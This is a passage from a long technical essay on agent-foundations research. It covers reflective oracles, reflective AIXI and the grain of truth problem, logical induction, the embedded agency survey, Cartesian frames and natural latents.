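Their solution is another imaginary device, which programs can consult about any program, including programs that consult the same device. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and it asks roughly whether $T$ outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. The oracle replies 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it may choose its reply by chance. Let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that it replies 1, and $\lambda_T^O(b\mid x)$ the probability that $T$ outputs $b$ when it has access to the oracle. The oracle is reflective if every query meets two conditions, given here in the notation of Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*:

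$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0$$

Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The oracle must reply yes when $p$ is 0.6 and no when $p$ is 0.8. At exactly 0.7 neither condition applies, so the oracle may give either reply or pick one at random. Its replies are less constrained for programs that sometimes run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops, any reply is allowed for every $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7.

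This freedom removes the paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program can ask about itself because a standard trick lets programs obtain their own source code. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle replies yes. The program outputs 1 whenever the reply is no, so it outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

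- If $q$ is below one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The first condition then requires $q=1$, a contradiction.
- If $q$ is above one half, the program outputs 0 more than half the time. The second condition then requires $q=0$, which is also a contradiction.
- If $q$ is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither condition applies and nothing is inconsistent.

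Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this query with probability 0.5, and the program, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, outputs 1 with probability 0.5. If the query uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7, and the program then outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

### Why such an oracle exists

It is easy to find the right odds for one program. A reflective oracle has to get them right for all programs at once, though, and the programs may ask about each other in circles. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that this is possible by starting from an arbitrary guess, which may be wildly inconsistent. The guess assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every query, for the oracle's chance of replying yes, and another to every program, for its chance of outputting 1. They then define a rule for correcting guesses:

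1. The number for a query becomes 1 if the guessed chance for its program is above $p$, and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
2. The number for a program becomes whatever follows from the program's first step. If it halts there, this is 1 or 0 according to its output. If it flips a coin, the new number is the average of the guesses for the two ways in which it might continue. If it consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the guessed chance of each reply.

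A guess that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. The proof shows that such a guess exists by using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria. The theorem requires that the permitted corrections of any guess form a set without gaps. This requirement is met because the oracle can answer randomly at the threshold, with any probability of saying yes from zero to one. If it could only answer a definite yes or no, there would be a gap between the two. For the defiant program, the rule involves just two numbers, and it can leave them unchanged only if both are one half.

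The resemblance to Nash's theorem arises because agents can use a reflective oracle to choose actions. With two actions, one query is enough. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected utilities of the actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(u_1-u_0+1)/2$, asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. Suppose action 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 0.75. The program outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

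If two such agents play Matching Pennies, each one's query depends on the other's, and the only consistent replies make both agents show heads half the time. In general, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets its two conditions on their queries, and every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some oracle. For example, when two drivers must each pick a side of the road, both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another. These correspond to different oracles, and the drivers avoid a collision because they consult the same one.

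### Reflective Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used a reflective oracle to define a Solomonoff inductor that is among its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that may use the oracle, takes the bits seen so far and outputs the next one. Some of these programs never output anything, but they can be repaired with the oracle. The repaired program queries the oracle on whether the original outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then flips a coin. On heads, it outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it moves the threshold to 3/4 if the answer was yes or to 1/4 if it was no, and repeats the process, halving the range each time.

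If the original program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, the replies at 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 9/16 are yes, no, no and yes, matching the first binary digits of 0.6 (0.1001...). The first reply decides the output with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, so the repaired program also outputs 1 with probability 0.6. If the original might run forever, the repaired program divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. This removes the gap in probability that makes Solomonoff's $M$ a semimeasure.

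To predict the next bit, the inductor draws a repaired program at random, favoring short ones. It keeps the program with the same probability that the program would have produced the bits seen so far, and otherwise draws again. Once it keeps a program, it outputs that program's next bit. This is equivalent to deleting the refuted hypotheses and rescaling the rest. Every step uses only coin flips and the oracle, so the inductor is itself an oracle program.

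The inductor's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any world that an oracle program can generate. Putnam's argument no longer works against it. One can still build a world that uses the oracle to find the bit the inductor rates less likely, then outputs that bit. But the oracle's random replies turn the world into a sequence of fair coin tosses, and the inductor learns to give each bit a probability of 50%, which is the best any predictor could do.

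The same construction gives reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds with other reflective AIXIs in them. A reflective AIXI that learns it lives in such a world roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor cautioned at the end of their presentation that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles", and that a real predictor that reasons about other predictors will be uncertain about mathematical facts. In *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), a summary on MIRI's research forum, Jessica Taylor, who worked on both papers, called reflective oracles a useful model and naturalized induction "still an open problem".

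### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had studied a version of the problem decades earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a game forever, start with beliefs about each other's strategies and always choose the best reply to those beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies that the others actually use. This condition is called a grain of truth, which is also another name for realizability. It is difficult to find a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

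A small set of strategies can contain the best reply to any belief about which of them the opponent is using. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each does better by defecting. The set contains the strategy "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for each $t$, plus the version with no round limit, which defects only after the other player has. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best reply falls outside the set. This is the usual outcome, because a Bayesian player generally has to be more powerful than whatever it has beliefs about.

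Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved the problem with a much larger set, $\mathcal M^O_{\mathrm{refl}}$, which contains every environment that a program with access to the reflective oracle $O$ can generate, with any missing probability filled in as before. Give each environment $\nu$ in the set a starting weight $w(\nu)$, for example according to the length of its program, and let $h$ be the history of actions and percepts so far. The agent's forecast of its next percept $e$ after action $a$ is the mixture

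$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M^O_{\mathrm{refl}}}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

They proved that this mixture, once completed by the oracle, is a member of the set, and that for every environment in the set some optimal policy is an oracle program. The agent compares two actions with a single query, as before. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may reply at random, which does no harm. A program that instead calculated both values to more and more decimal places would never finish if they were equal.

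These two facts imply that an agent that plans with $\xi$ is also an oracle program, so the set includes environments that contain such agents. Each agent can have a grain of truth about the others, even though all are equally powerful. MIRI announced the result in June 2016 as the solution to a longstanding open problem in game theory.

### Limit computability

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way of finding one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a reflective oracle that is limit computable, meaning that some program can produce an endless series of guesses that settles on each of the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

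Their algorithm lists all possible queries and builds the oracle in stages. At stage $k$ it assigns odds to the first $k$ queries, in multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps each and checks whether their output so far violates the two conditions. If not, it goes on to stage $k+1$ and refines the odds. If no refinement passes the check, it goes back a stage and tries different odds. Some reflective oracle exists, and rounding off its odds gives a sequence that passes every check, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each stage has finitely many options, so the algorithm revises each stage's odds only finitely often.

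Unlike a halting oracle, a reflective oracle cannot decide whether any given program halts. If it could, a program could use it to work out the oracle's own odds on a question about that program, and then always do the opposite. The oracle's random replies hide just enough information to prevent this.

Optimal agents for these environments are therefore limit computable as well, which is an improvement on ordinary AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that ordinary AIXI is not limit computable, and could only offer a limit-computable agent that comes within a small margin of its expected reward. The improvement has no practical use yet, because the search algorithm does not indicate when its answers have become reliable.

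### Learning a game that nobody has explained

The optimal agents in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem know what game they are in. If they also have to learn the game, a grain of truth, meaning a prior that gives the truth positive probability, no longer guarantees that they approach an equilibrium. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give an example with Matching Pennies in which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two rounds out of three, and player 2 could do better by switching to tails. But each player starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever. Neither experiments, so neither learns that this belief is false, and they never approach an equilibrium even though both are Bayesians whose priors contain a grain of truth.

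Thompson sampling makes the agents experiment. Each agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were certain that environment was the real one, and then picks again. How long it acts before picking again depends on how much it discounts the future. If each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before, the next 7 steps carry half of the total weight and the next 44 carry 99%. The periods between picks cover a growing share of the remaining weight, so they get longer over time.

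If every agent in a computable environment uses Thompson sampling over $\mathcal M^O_{\mathrm{refl}}$, then for any margin $\varepsilon$ the probability that a given agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply approaches 1. The proof relies on a property called asymptotic optimality. It requires that the expected gap between the best possible future reward, $V^*_\mu(h)$, and what the agent's policy $\pi$ will earn, $V^\pi_\mu(h)$, shrinks to zero:

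$$\mathbb E^\pi_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\to 0$$

Both values start from the history the agent has produced. An agent that drops an anvil on itself in the first round and earns nothing afterwards meets this standard, because from that point no policy could earn more. So the theorem describes agents that learn to play well against each other, but it doesn't show that they learn to avoid irreversible accidents. Thompson sampling also makes them try things that a cautious Bayesian would not. The forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage* describes the result as the most serious attack on the problem to date, and calls for gentler exploration and stronger kinds of equilibrium, in which agents would respond well even in situations that never come up.

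### What the 2025 paper adds

Leike and Taylor returned to the subject in 2025 with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The paper first constructs the set of strategies needed to apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to the 2016 paper's agents, and proves that the set is suitable. The 2016 paper did neither, though it asserted that the theorem applies. It also wrongly said that the players must know that their opponents are Bayesian.

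The new paper constructs a single strategy, $\zeta$, that represents a player's uncertainty about an unknown opponent. For every oracle-computable strategy $\pi$ there is a positive constant $c$ such that $\zeta\ge c\,\pi$, the same kind of inequality used to prove Solomonoff's convergence theorem. Players who know the game and use $\zeta$ as their belief about each opponent converge to approximate equilibrium without being forced to explore. In Matching Pennies with heavy discounting, they end up showing heads about half the time, although Bayesian theory does not require players to randomize. The paper also extends reflective oracles from single bits to larger sets of actions and percepts, and uses them to build an agent that predicts its own actions. Work on such agents continued separately.

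Game theorists had published several proofs that this sort of convergence is impossible, and Wyeth and colleagues explain why these don't apply. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for example, pointed out that a rational player randomizes in Matching Pennies only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good, and exact ties practically never happen if a small random amount is added to each payoff. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their set of games is countable, so it can't include every real-valued change to the payoffs. They add that the oracle assigns the missing probability of programs that never stop, and that this can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two options exactly equal.

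The reply is mathematically sound, but it relies on the oracle both to answer questions and to adjust all the players' beliefs until they are consistent with each other. Everyone therefore has to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues write that it is "hard to see how" that assumption could be justified. They suggest it might be reasonable for people who share a culture, or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural for an agent modeling itself, since only one reasoner's beliefs have to be consistent. That makes reflective oracles more promising for naturalized induction than for games between strangers.

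### Prices on logical sentences

A reasoner without an oracle has to predict the results of computations it can't finish, so it faces the logical uncertainty that Soares and Fallenstein illustrated with the box of levers and ramps. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a digit of π to show where standard probability theory fails.

In that theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because it implies every mathematical truth, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

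Garrabrant and colleagues replace this demand with a weaker one, expressed in terms of a stock market. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day $n$ is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems, for instance every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters by day $n$. A good reasoner should price sentences sensibly long before their proofs appear.

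Traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader is a method for producing an order each day from the prices up to and including that day's. Say sentence A costs 40 cents and sentence B costs 30 cents. An order to buy three shares of A and sell two of B costs 60 cents. What it will earn depends on which sentences are true:

| | B true | B false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A true | gain of $0.40 | gain of $2.40 |
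| A false | loss of $2.60 | loss of $0.60 |

As theorems appear, they rule out some of these cases. Let $T_i$ be the trader's order on day $i$, let $D_n$ be the theorems published by day $n$, and let $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ be all the ways of assigning true and false to sentences that agree with $D_n$ and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if the set of possible values of its holdings,

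$$\Big\{\mathbb W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb W\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\Big\},$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a fixed amount at most and can make unlimited gains. Someone who buys another share of an unprovable sentence every day doesn't qualify, because the possible losses grow forever. The logical induction criterion is that no trader who can compute its orders in polynomial time exploits the market. Polynomial time means that the work on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

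Suppose the reasoner kept pricing sentences of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents. About one in ten would pay out, so a trader who bought them in careful amounts would profit without limit. This requirement rules that out, so the price must approach 10 cents unless there is a quick way to calculate the digits. Similarly, a trader who buys the cheaper of "A" and "not not A" and sells the other will force the two prices together. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability and predict sequences of bits at least as well as Solomonoff's universal prior, up to a constant factor.

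Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all the efficient traders into one, adding more of them each day, and then searches for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Reflective oracles use random replies for the same purpose. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at any other would leave the market with no stable price. If the trader instead shifts gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which it does neither. The reasoner's price for such sentences settles toward 50 cents, close enough that no trader can tell whether it is above or below.

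### What a logical inductor knows about itself

A logical inductor's probabilities on each day are the output of a computation, so its language contains sentences about them. It eventually learns to assign accurate probabilities to these sentences. If its probability for some claim is clearly between 60% and 70%, it will eventually be nearly certain that the probability is in that range. It can remain unsure when the probability is close to 60% or 70%, and this uncertainty lets it avoid paradox.

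A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. On the assumption that another year of calculation will raise its probability for a claim above 80%, it already gives the claim a probability of about 80% or more. This had looked difficult because Gödel and others showed that a formal system can't have strong forms of trust in its own proofs. The same obstacle lay behind MIRI's earlier trouble with agents that reason about their future versions. This kind of self-trust turns out to be easier to achieve with probabilities that are never quite exact than with proofs.

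Garrabrant and colleagues call their theory a partial solution. They list 17 properties from the literature that a method for handling logical uncertainty should have, and their algorithm has the first 12. It isn't efficient, and it doesn't select which questions are worth thinking about. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so an agent that has to make a decision on day 50, for example, can't rely on them.

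### Neither method finds the reasoner in the world

Suppose the robot with the screwdriver runs reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses now include worlds with a circuit board that runs a reflective AIXI, and it can predict that a screwdriver through the board would stop that machine. But nothing in the hypothesis identifies that machine as the one making the prediction. As in ordinary AIXI, the agent's actions are free inputs to the environment, which Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein call "only contextual". The robot therefore plans as if it could keep acting on the environment from outside after the board has broken. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that such agents must reason about themselves "as just another physical system", but reflective AIXI reasons this way only about other agents.

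Of the six tests, reflective oracles make the most progress on the one about size, because the agent no longer gives zero weight to worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. But they do this by giving the agent and the world the same oracle, which makes the agent as powerful as its world, whereas a real agent is much weaker. They also partly meet the test on environments, since the set $\mathcal M^O_{\mathrm{refl}}$ contains every computable world as well as worlds that contain agents that use the oracle. However, the approach does not define what it means for a world to embed an agent, and a reflective AIXI could not exist in a world with ordinary physics.

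The work on reflective oracles does little better on the test of location and options. In the 2015 game-theory paper, the world's program contains the agent's program. But the agent also receives a second program that gives the outcome each action would have, and passing the test requires explaining where that second program comes from. Reflective AIXI measures simplicity by program length and pursues rewards, as AIXI does, and its designers did not try to define success for an agent whose surroundings can alter it.

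Logical induction is more directly relevant to the test on size, because it describes a reasoner with limited computing power that has useful beliefs about computations too large for it to run. It has no environments, actions or goals, so most of the other tests don't apply. It might help with options if it could give sensible answers about what would follow if the agent's program output something it won't in fact output. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether it can.

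A logical inductor's beliefs about its own future prices are beliefs about what an algorithm outputs, and their truth doesn't depend on any machine. If the robot destroys its circuit board tonight, the algorithm's output for tomorrow doesn't change, and the inductor may have predicted it correctly. To foresee that this output will never be computed, the inductor would also need beliefs about which physical object is running the algorithm.

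## The embedded agency survey of 2018 and the work that followed it

By 2018, MIRI had partial answers to separate parts of the problem Soares set out in 2015, but no theory that joined them. Two of its researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then redescribed the whole subject as embedded agency. *Embedded Agency*, which they call an informal survey of obstacles, appeared as a series of hand-drawn posts in October and November 2018 and as a paper in early 2019. They revised it heavily in August 2020. Demski, quoted in *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”* (2020), said the first version often "gestured at an idea" without going far enough to explain it.

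### Alexei and Emmy

"Embedded Agency" describes an agent called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain because it isn't part of the game.

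"Embedded Agency" describes an agent named Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change and smaller than it. She has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is made of the same materials as everything else in the world, so she can study and improve herself, and other things can damage her.

AIXI is a theory of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand how Alexei works when they look at its formula, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide what is missing into four areas, which they regard as entangled parts of one problem:

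- Decision theory asks how Emmy can compare her options when she will take only one of them and the others will never happen.
- The study of embedded world-models asks how she can represent a world that is bigger than she is and includes her.
- Robust delegation is the problem of making sure that a more capable successor, which may be her own later self, still pursues her goals.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping parts of her own mind from working toward goals that conflict with hers.

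Naturalized induction belongs to the second area, where it is one of seven listed problems.

### A model that has to fit inside its world

An exact model of Emmy's world would include an exact model of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is. That can't fit inside her head, so any model she has must leave something out. A reader of the post *Embedded World-Models* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) asked whether she could use a rough simulation of herself, as people do when they imagine how a conversation will go. Another reader replied that she would then have to reason approximately about the results of her own computations, which is the problem of logical uncertainty again.

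Rough models often work well in practice, but they are a problem for the theory because a Bayesian learns by ruling out false hypotheses, and here every hypothesis is false. Even without realizability, the inequality behind Solomonoff's convergence theorem guarantees that the reasoner predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant think it is misleading to say that AIXI assumes a computable world, because this guarantee means it predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor in any world.

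Without realizability, the reasoner's beliefs may never settle, and its 70% forecasts may not come true 70% of the time. It can also be wrong about averages, hidden variables and causes. All existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, assume realizability.

A coin is enough to show how beliefs can fail to settle. Suppose the coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two thirds of the time and that it lands heads one third of the time. It starts with equal confidence in each. Every head doubles the odds in favor of the first hypothesis and every tail halves them, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are

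$$\frac{P(\text{two thirds})}{P(\text{one third})}=2^{\,h-t}$$

When heads are ahead by 10, the reasoner is 99.9% sure of the first hypothesis. But in a long run of fair tosses, tails will eventually be ahead by 10, and the reasoner will then be 99.9% sure of the second. It will keep switching between the two forever. Its total penalty stays within one unit of the better hypothesis's, as the inequality requires, but this guarantee is of little use because in the long run both hypotheses do worse than a forecaster who always says 50%.

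Demski and Garrabrant take their example of oscillating beliefs from mathematics. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior over mathematical statements therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and a reasoner's beliefs will swing wildly as it updates that prior on one proved theorem after another.

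For example, suppose Emmy gives an unproved conjecture $S$ even odds. She also gives statements $B$ and $C$ a probability of one half each and considers them unrelated to $S$. A proof of "if $S$ is false, then $B$ is true" removes half of the cases in which $S$ is false, so the odds on $S$ rise to two to one. A proof of "if $S$ is true, then $C$ is true" then removes half of the cases in which $S$ is true, which makes the odds even again. There are infinitely many theorems of both kinds, since any provable $B$ or $C$ yields one. Her confidence in $S$ can therefore go up and down for as long as she keeps learning, depending on the order in which she sees the proofs.

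Logical induction avoids this by giving up Bayesian updating, and the survey describes it as an early attempt at what Emmy needs. In 2020 Demski wrote a longer essay, *Radical Probabilism*, on good reasoning without Bayesian updating. According to MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020), a recurring theme of the essay is that beliefs should converge even when realizability fails. Infra-Bayesianism, begun the same year, has a similar aim and uses sets of probability distributions.

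### Tables, chairs and atoms

Emmy might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. So she needs high-level models that contain things like tables and chairs, and more detailed models for when the high-level ones are too inaccurate. Standard probability theory doesn't explain when to switch between them. The models may also contradict each other. This can be harmless, because high-level models are only approximations, or it can mean one of them needs revision.

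The models needn't be ordered from lower to higher level either. One reader of *Embedded World-Models* pointed out that the same people can be grouped by family, organization or ideology, and that none of these groupings is at a higher level than the others.

When an agent improves its model of the world, the things it values may not appear in the new one. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis, a term from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc. Soares's diamond-making agent would have one if it discovered that atoms are not fundamental. Demski and Garrabrant think that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, and that this is why people can keep their values when their knowledge of physics changes radically. On this view, the agent's goal should refer to diamonds as they appear in a high-level model, which could stay the same through several changes in the theory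 of matter. They also ask what should happen to values when the high-level model itself changes, but they have no answer.

### Emmy in her own model

Emmy has to include herself in her model of the world, and her beliefs can change that world. "Embedded Agency" compares her to someone mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. No map of the final route can then be correct. Reflective oracles resolve such cases by answering at random, but only for agents with unlimited computing power.

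A large enough world may also contain copies of Emmy that run the same program and have had the same experiences. It is then unclear whether her decision controls only her own body or theirs as well. She also has to use anthropic reasoning, which means accounting for the number of copies when she reasons about her situation.

"Embedded Agency" discusses naturalized induction in only a few short paragraphs. Demski and Garrabrant repeat Bensinger's suggestion that an agent might keep three things apart: what it knows by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They doubt that this is the right structure, partly because it is "not how we imagine babies learning". They also cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea of a view from nowhere, since each hypothesis about the universe describes a world as if seen from outside. They find this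 a strange way for an agent inside the world to think about it.

### From a formula to a map of problems

The survey has no counterpart to the scoring formula and prior that Soares wanted in 2015, and it gives a reason to distrust such formulas. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's measure describes a very intelligent designer who stands outside the universe and chooses an agent to put into it. The same objection would apply to the formula Soares wanted, because someone has to insert different algorithms into the same world and compare their scores. That person must first divide the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", which Demski and Garrabrant call most of the work.

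The change improved the diagnosis. The survey connects Soares's short argument that a bounded inductor excludes its own world with a family of failures in Bayesian learning. It also gave researchers a reason to look for something other than a better prior. But the change left no clear standard of success. With a formula, someone could have proved that a proposal works or that it doesn't qualify. Nothing in the survey would settle whether a proposed theory of Emmy is correct, so the six tests drawn from the 2015 report remain more useful for judging proposals.

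### What reflective AIXI does to the survey's claims

The blogger nostalgebraist (2018), in *When does rationality as search have nontrivial implications*, doubted that a theory like AIXI for embedded agents is even reasonable to want. Nostalgebraist argued that ideal theories all start with a set of strategies that agents could carry out, and define ideal behavior as searching the whole set for the ones that do best on the evidence. The search itself takes too much computation to be in the set. Any agent that someone can build is one strategy in the set, and its good features, such as averaging over several models, are already part of that strategy. The ideal theory therefore describes only the extra benefit of a search that nobody can run.

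A commenter answered that a cut-down version of Shannon's ideal search works decently in chess, where a program searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning. nostalgebraist replied that many infinite series add up to π, but some are far more accurate than others after a few terms. Their shared limit can't explain why one does better than another. Sterkenburg later made a similar criticism of Solomonoff induction.

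In the survey, Demski and Garrabrant defend their work by comparing themselves to a theorist who studies an algorithm that no one would ever run, because it helps explain algorithms that people do run. This is a good reason to study AIXI, but it doesn't show that a similar theory exists for Emmy, and they say that her problems differ in kind from AIXI's.

Another commenter brought up reflective AIXI, which can learn about worlds containing agents as powerful as itself, and argued that it differs from a realistic embedded agent only in its resources. nostalgebraist hadn't known how relevant the results on reflective AIXI were, and then used them to challenge the survey. Demski and Garrabrant had written that embedded agents are non-Bayesian and need resource-limited, logically uncertain updates. nostalgebraist objected that both statements are "clearly false for reflective AIXI", which is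 a Bayesian with unlimited resources, and asked them to clarify what they meant by "embedded".

The revised survey contains a partial answer. MIRI listed reflective oracles among the topics of the 2020 update, and Demski and Garrabrant now note that agents based on these oracles have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. So Demski and Garrabrant count an agent as embedded only if it is also weaker than its world. The survey still has the sentence calling embedded agents non-Bayesian, without this qualification.

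nostalgebraist was right about the wording. As a counterexample, however, reflective AIXI is only half embedded, since its own actions still come from outside the world. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that the trouble with Bayesian updating comes from being smaller than the world. An agent as powerful as its world can have a true hypothesis about it and learn in the ordinary way.

### Cartesian frames

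Garrabrant's next project dealt with the hole for the agent. He published it as a series of posts from October 2020, and a year later Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, presented part of it to philosophers. Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ is a triple

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot\,:A\times E\to W$$

$A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of possible states of the environment, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from option $a$ in state $e$. A small frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each option and a column for each state.

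A room with a heater and a window gives four possible worlds: $w_1$ (heater on, window open), $w_2$ (on, shut), $w_3$ (off, open) and $w_4$ (off, shut). In the left-hand frame below, the agent is the thermostat that controls the heater. In the right-hand frame, the agent is the person who controls the window.

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{open} & \text{shut}\\ \hline \text{on} & w_1 & w_2\\ \text{off} & w_3 & w_4\end{array}\qquad\qquad\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{on} & \text{off}\\ \hline \text{open} & w_1 & w_3\\ \text{shut} & w_2 & w_4\end{array}$$

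Each matrix is the transpose of the other, which the theory calls its dual. Four worlds can be arranged in a two-by-two grid in 24 ways, but swapping the rows or the columns changes nothing important, so there are six different frames. In one of the four besides this pair, the agent is a controller that can see the window and can be set to heat only when it is shut or only when it is open. If the thermostat and the person count as one agent, the frame has four rows and a single column. All these boundaries fit the same four worlds, and $W$ provides no basis for choosing among them.

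The agent's options also depend on how finely the world is described. A coarser description might record only whether the room is warm, which requires the heater to be on and the window shut. The thermostat's matrix then has "warm" in one cell and "cold" in the other three, so its choice matters only when the window is shut. If the description records only the window's position, the two rows are identical. In the theory, identical rows merge into one, so the thermostat no longer has a choice.

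Frames can also represent an agent that changes. Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent that has committed itself to only some of its options as a subagent of its earlier self. The subagent's frame has fewer rows. One could describe a thermostat stuck in the "on" position in the same way. This partly addresses Soares's worry that the boundary between agent and environment may move.

The theory of Cartesian frames doesn't explain where the agent's options come from. Each frame defines the agent as separate from its environment and free to choose. In one of the survey's puzzles, an agent can take $5 or $10 and already knows that it will take the $10. Its probability of taking the $5 is zero, so when it tries to calculate what would happen if it did, it divides zero by zero. A Cartesian frame has a row for taking the $5 only because whoever wrote the matrix put it there. The theory also doesn't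 describe how a reasoner could learn from its observations which frame it is in, which naturalized induction requires.

### Wentworth's work on abstraction

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, began his work on embedded agency in 2019 by studying high-level models. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), the latest in a series of annual updates, still treats abstraction as a bottleneck for understanding embedded agency and for interpreting what AI systems have learned.

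His standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, only the gas's initial energy, volume and number of molecules still help an observer predict its state. This is equally true for a human and a superintelligence, because the information is lost in the gas itself. If much of the world is like this, that helps explain how Emmy can manage with a model far smaller than her world.

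The main theorem is in Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for } i=1,2$$

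The equation requires that, once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. $H$ measures remaining uncertainty in bits, so the inequality requires that either part alone almost determines $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions when the parts are two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk is enough to work out the temperature, and the molecules in the two chunks are otherwise unrelated.

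When $\varepsilon$ is zero and Bob's variable also satisfies the equation, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" holds because Bob's variable must contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, which includes Alice's variable, $\Lambda$. The "only if" holds because Bob's variable could be $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself, so Alice's must be computable from each of them.

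The theorem also tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

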